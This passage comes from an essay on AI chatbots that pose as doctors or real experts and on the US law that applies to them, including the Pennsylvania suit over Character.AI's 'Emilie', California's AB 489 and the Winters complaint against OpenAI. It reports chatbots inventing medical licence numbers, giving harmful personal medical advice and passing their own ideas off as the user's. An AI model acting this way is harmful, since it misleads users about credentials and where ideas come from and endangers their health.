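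The results on delegation are mixed. The dial greatly increased cheating, but people who had to put their request into words asked for dishonesty only about a quarter of the time, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines for it more than they asked humans. A man who types "Tell me it's fine to read her messages" may feel about as responsible as if he had asked a friend to say so. None of these experiments used a borrowed name or measured how much other people blame the person who delegates. His girlfriend might be more forgiving because a well-known coach seemed to approve, or angrier because he had trusted a machine.

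Chatbots can also credit users with ideas that came from the software. Tuor, who wrote his essay with Claude, calls this "attribution laundering". In his example, a user types a muddled question. The chatbot replies, "You're touching on a really important tension here", and supplies a conclusion the user had not reached, when it could have said, "I think you may be conflating two separate issues." Tuor argues that people keep some distance from an idea when they know it came from a chatbot, but not when they think they worked it out themselves.

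A double could borrow the authority of the person it imitates while presenting its advice as the user's own conclusion. For example, a coach's double might tell a woman, "You already know this relationship is over." If she leaves and regrets it, she may blame only herself. The Chopra chatbot's appeal to Bucar's own "discernment" worked similarly, although Bucar noticed it.

Tuor presents an argument without an experiment, but his essay contains a small demonstration. It prints his ideas in green and Claude's in blue, and only 28 per cent of the text is green. An appendix lists his prompts, including one telling Claude that it had wrongly credited him with finding a gap in the existing research, since Claude had done the literature review.

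## How the law treats simulated professionals and borrowed identities

If the subscriber who had a seizure after halving his sedative took his case to an American lawyer, she would probably look first at two kinds of law about false or borrowed identity. *Licensing law* protects the public by barring people from practising certain professions, or claiming to be qualified for them, without a licence. The right of publicity, which Julia Angwin is using against Grammarly's owner, protects people whose names a business uses without permission.

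Neither fits his case well. The sleep specialist agreed to lend her name, and if she hadn't, the legal claim would belong to her, not him. She has a medical licence. Her AI double doesn't, but it never said it had one, and the app told him he was talking to an AI. His lawyer could still argue that approving half a dose is practising medicine, whatever the speaker claims to be. A man who left his wife on the advice of a dating coach's authorised double could not make that argument, because giving dating advice doesn't require a licence.

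### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

The best-known test of licensing law concerns "Emilie", the chatbot that claimed to be a doctor of psychiatry. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on behalf of the state's medical board. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

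The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication would help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

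Pennsylvania has no law specifically about chatbots, so it relies on its Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, for example by using a title such as "physician". The state argues that Emilie's title and false licence number are enough to break this rule. The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt. If the court agrees that the company practised medicine unlawfully, the Act requires it to order the company to stop.

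In the complaint, the state asks for that order but no money. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* adds that the state wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

One difficulty for the state is that the company did not write Emilie, which the law firm Dechert (2026) describes as user-created. A user supplied the persona, the model apparently made up the licence number, and the company ran the service. The state has sued only the company, on the theory that it practises medicine by "allowing" such a character to talk to the public. A court could accept this theory and still ask how much the company knew about one character among more than eighteen million. But anyone could find Emilie by searching the site for "psychiatry".

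### The defence that Emilie is fiction

Character Technologies declined to comment on the lawsuit but issued a statement pointing to disclaimers that tell users characters are not real people and that what they say "should be treated as fiction" (Levy, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*, 2026). A spokesperson said the disclaimers appear "in every chat" and warn against relying on characters for professional advice (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026).

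An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practising medicine, and a chatbot that plays one in a hospital drama arguably isn't either. According to Dechert, the company argues in part that someone who knows an exchange is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would be stronger against an injured user seeking damages than against Pennsylvania's medical board. The board doesn't need an injured user to bring its case, so whether anybody believed Emilie may not matter.

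The disclaimers could also help the company because a court might decide that a character labelled as fiction does not hold anyone forth as a doctor. But the investigator was no longer following any obvious story when he asked about a licence in his home state, and Emilie answered, "I actually am licensed in PA." Her reply contradicted the notice on the screen.

### False licences on five other sites

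Other chatbots besides Emilie have posed as doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organisation Spotlight PA in June 2026. A reporter chose or created a doctor character where possible, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

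"Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 1,300 followers, suggested depression, claimed five years of practice and gave the licence number 12345. The Replika character at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor.

Those two cases deserve different treatment. A stranger who finds Dr. Jenna has no part in inventing her qualifications, but the reporter using Replika had just typed in his doctor's, so it would be odd to say he was deceived about the doctor. Still, a company that can make its chatbot refuse to give medical advice at first could presumably also stop it from inventing a licence number later.

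Kindroid told White that its model invents a licence number just as it would invent a patient's history, and that the model cannot consult the medical board's register. This is a fair description of how language models work, but it is also a reason to block the answer, since the company knows that any number its model gives will be made up. The test was small and focused on sites where problems were likely, so it cannot show how often users encounter chatbots posing as doctors. It does show that leading general-purpose chatbots could avoid this mistake in mid-2026.

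### What the bankruptcy means for the case

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's request. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and announced a court-supervised sale, which it expected to complete by the end of November or early December. It said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million.

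When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it automatically stop. American law lets governments continue cases that enforce their regulatory powers, but doesn't let them use those cases to collect money from the company. Pennsylvania is seeking an order and no money, so its case can probably continue.

Winning might achieve less than the state hoped, however. If the platform closes, Emilie will go offline anyway. If a buyer keeps it running, an order against Character Technologies might not bind the new owner, and the state could have to sue again. If the case ends without a ruling, the operators of Talkie and Kindroid still won't know whether a fiction label protects them. Users with claims for damages are worse off than the state, because they would have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds of the sale.

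Forty attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, have tried to influence the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they filed a notice seeking protections for children and users' private conversations, some of which are about mental health. They warned that a buyer could reverse the limits the company had voluntarily placed on minors. A buyer could also reverse any voluntary limit on characters that pose as doctors.

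### California's AB 489

California's Assembly Bill 489, a law aimed at AI misrepresentation, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law, Targeting AI Misrepresentation* (2025).

California already banned certain titles, letters and phrases that falsely imply a licence to practise a health-care profession. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill applies those bans to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". "Functionality" matters because a false doctor often makes its claims in conversation rather than in an advertisement. "Develops or deploys" means the company that trains a model and the company that builds an app with it can both be liable.

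The California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025) lets state licensing boards and enforcement agencies act against developers and deployers. It also bans wording which implies that advice from an AI comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license or certificate", as the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version put it. Under that earlier version, every use of a banned term would count as a separate violation, so a busy chatbot could break the rule thousands of times a day.

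Emilie would be an easy case under this law, but the sleep specialist's double is harder. The specialist is licensed, so the title "Dr" is accurate, and the app discloses that an AI is answering. But if the double writes "In my clinic, I'd start you on half", a board could argue that the sentence implies a licensed human is giving the advice. This question could matter to the medical experts who license their knowledge to Onix, but not to Tony Robbins, since the law covers only health care.

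### A lawsuit over a chatbot with no persona

Scott Winters, a pastor who lives in Florida, accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence in a suit filed in San Francisco in 2026. ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, did not adopt a doctor's persona when it advised him. If he wins on that claim, an AI company can be liable even when its chatbot does not use a persona.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out Winters's allegations. He began using GPT-4o in June 2024, mostly for general questions. That October, when he asked why his thigh went numb, the chatbot listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. As his questions became more personal, it gave this advice less often. It eventually told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. It advised him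 to stay in his recliner and move as little as possible.

On 13 July 2025, Winters nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in his lungs. His doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused the clots. Hours earlier, he had mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot had told him it was "not something dangerous".

Two of the laws Winters cites concern licensing. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine, or to advertise or claim that they do. The other is the section created by AB 489. Neither is mainly a tool for injured patients, but Winters invokes a rule of evidence that would help him use them against OpenAI. If a defendant breaks a law and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect, a California court presumes that the defendant was careless. OpenAI would then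 have to prove that it took proper care.

The AB 489 claim looks weak. Winters was injured almost six months before the law took effect. He also has to argue that ChatGPT's confident manner and its use of his medical history implied that a licensed human was advising him. But he knew he was using ChatGPT, and people often speak confidently about others' health without implying that they have medical training.

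The claim under section 2052 is more promising because it concerns what the chatbot did as well as what it claimed to be. Listing the causes of dizziness in a reference book is not practising medicine, but telling a particular man what his dizzy spells mean and how to treat them is much closer to what doctors do. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec drew a similar distinction. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) quotes the company's answer that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. This is a better defence against the claim that ChatGPT posed as a doctor than against the claim that it did a doctor's work.

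A persona would still make a case easier to prove. Pennsylvania can point to one false licence number and doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Winters has to show that the advice caused his injury, and OpenAI may reply that he had been ill since 2022 and could have called a doctor at any time.

Other families have made the same accusation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a complaint alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine when it recommended drug doses to a man called Sam. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case close to the sedative example, in which a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. These are all allegations, and a court may find otherwise.

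### Banning the service instead of the title

Some states regulate what a chatbot may do, regardless of what it claims to be. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Such a rule can apply to a plain assistant as well as to a persona like Emilie. It can also cover an authorised simulation of a real therapist, which a ban on false titles might not cover.

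According to Dechert, New York's proposed Senate Bill S7263A would prevent operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Character Technologies relies on that disclosure as one of its defences. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An earlier version would have let users sue, but the amended bill does not.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
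|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | in force, but apparently no ruling yet on chatbots | practising medicine, or claiming authority to, without a licence |
| California's AB 489 | in force since 1 January 2026 | AI wording that implies a health-care licence |
| Therapy chatbot laws in seven states | enacted | AI that provides therapy |
| New York's S7263A | proposal, passed by the state Senate in May 2026 | operators that rely on an AI notice to avoid liability |
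| Pennsylvania's chatbot bill | proposal, passed by the state Senate in March 2026 | reminders that no human is present, and referrals to crisis services |

In June, both bills were still waiting for a vote in the other chamber. Pennsylvania's would require the kind of reminder that barely reduced persuasion in the experiments. New York's would at least prevent operators from using such a reminder as a complete defence.

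### Names, voices and digital replicas

Much of the recent law on AI impersonation responds to faked voices and videos, but a text chatbot can borrow an identity with only a name. The right of publicity covers that. *Is This Real?*, an overview of impersonation law from September 2026, describes the right as protecting a person's "name, likeness, voice, or other identifying attributes" from unauthorised commercial use. Angwin's claims are about her name, and Grammarly's software never imitated her voice.

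Newer laws on "digital replicas" often define a replica as a realistic copy of someone's voice or appearance. Such a definition would cover a chatbot that speaks in a cloned voice but might not cover one that only writes. In 2025, Pennsylvania made it a crime to use AI to create a "digital likeness" of someone without consent in order to "defraud or injure" another person (White, 2026, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*). It isn't clear that text alone counts as a likeness, and an operator that had told users the speaker was an AI could deny that it meant to defraud anyone.

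The right of publicity mainly restricts commercial use, and American law leaves people considerable room to discuss public figures. An assistant that reports what Peter Singer thinks about charity therefore faces less legal risk than a company that sells monthly subscriptions to an unauthorised imitation of him. Protection after death varies by state. In California it lasts 70 years, which covers Carl Sagan but not Kant.

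Even when the right clearly applies, it belongs to the person named, so people who followed bad advice from an unauthorised double need a different legal claim.

### Authorised doubles that claim no licence

If the person named has agreed to an AI double that claims no licence, users have to rely on more general law. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses from deceiving customers about things that matter to a purchase. Negligence and product-liability law can make a company pay for injuries caused by carelessness or a defective product. Winters makes claims of both kinds alongside his licensing claims.

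These laws would cover some of the cases that worry people most. If the tablet maker secretly paid for the double's magnesium recommendations, a regulator could treat the hidden payment as deceptive advertising, whether or not the specialist was licensed. If the operator knew that subscribers were asking about sedatives and let the double answer, an injured subscriber could argue that the operator was careless.

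They work less well when the harm is hard to prove. The man who left his wife would have to show either that the coach's double misled him about something specific or that the operator was careless. He would also have to show that he would otherwise have stayed, and put a monetary value on the loss of his marriage. A subscriber who merely trusted the double too much, because it had a familiar face and sounded confident, probably has no claim.

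If the expert is a doctor, her medical board can also discipline her, without deciding whether software can practise medicine. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says its AI task force is already looking at whether licensed professionals are misusing AI companions. The risk of losing her licence gives a sleep specialist a strong reason to find out what her double tells people about sedatives before she lends it her name. Matthew Hussey and Gabby Bernstein don't face that risk because they have no such licence.
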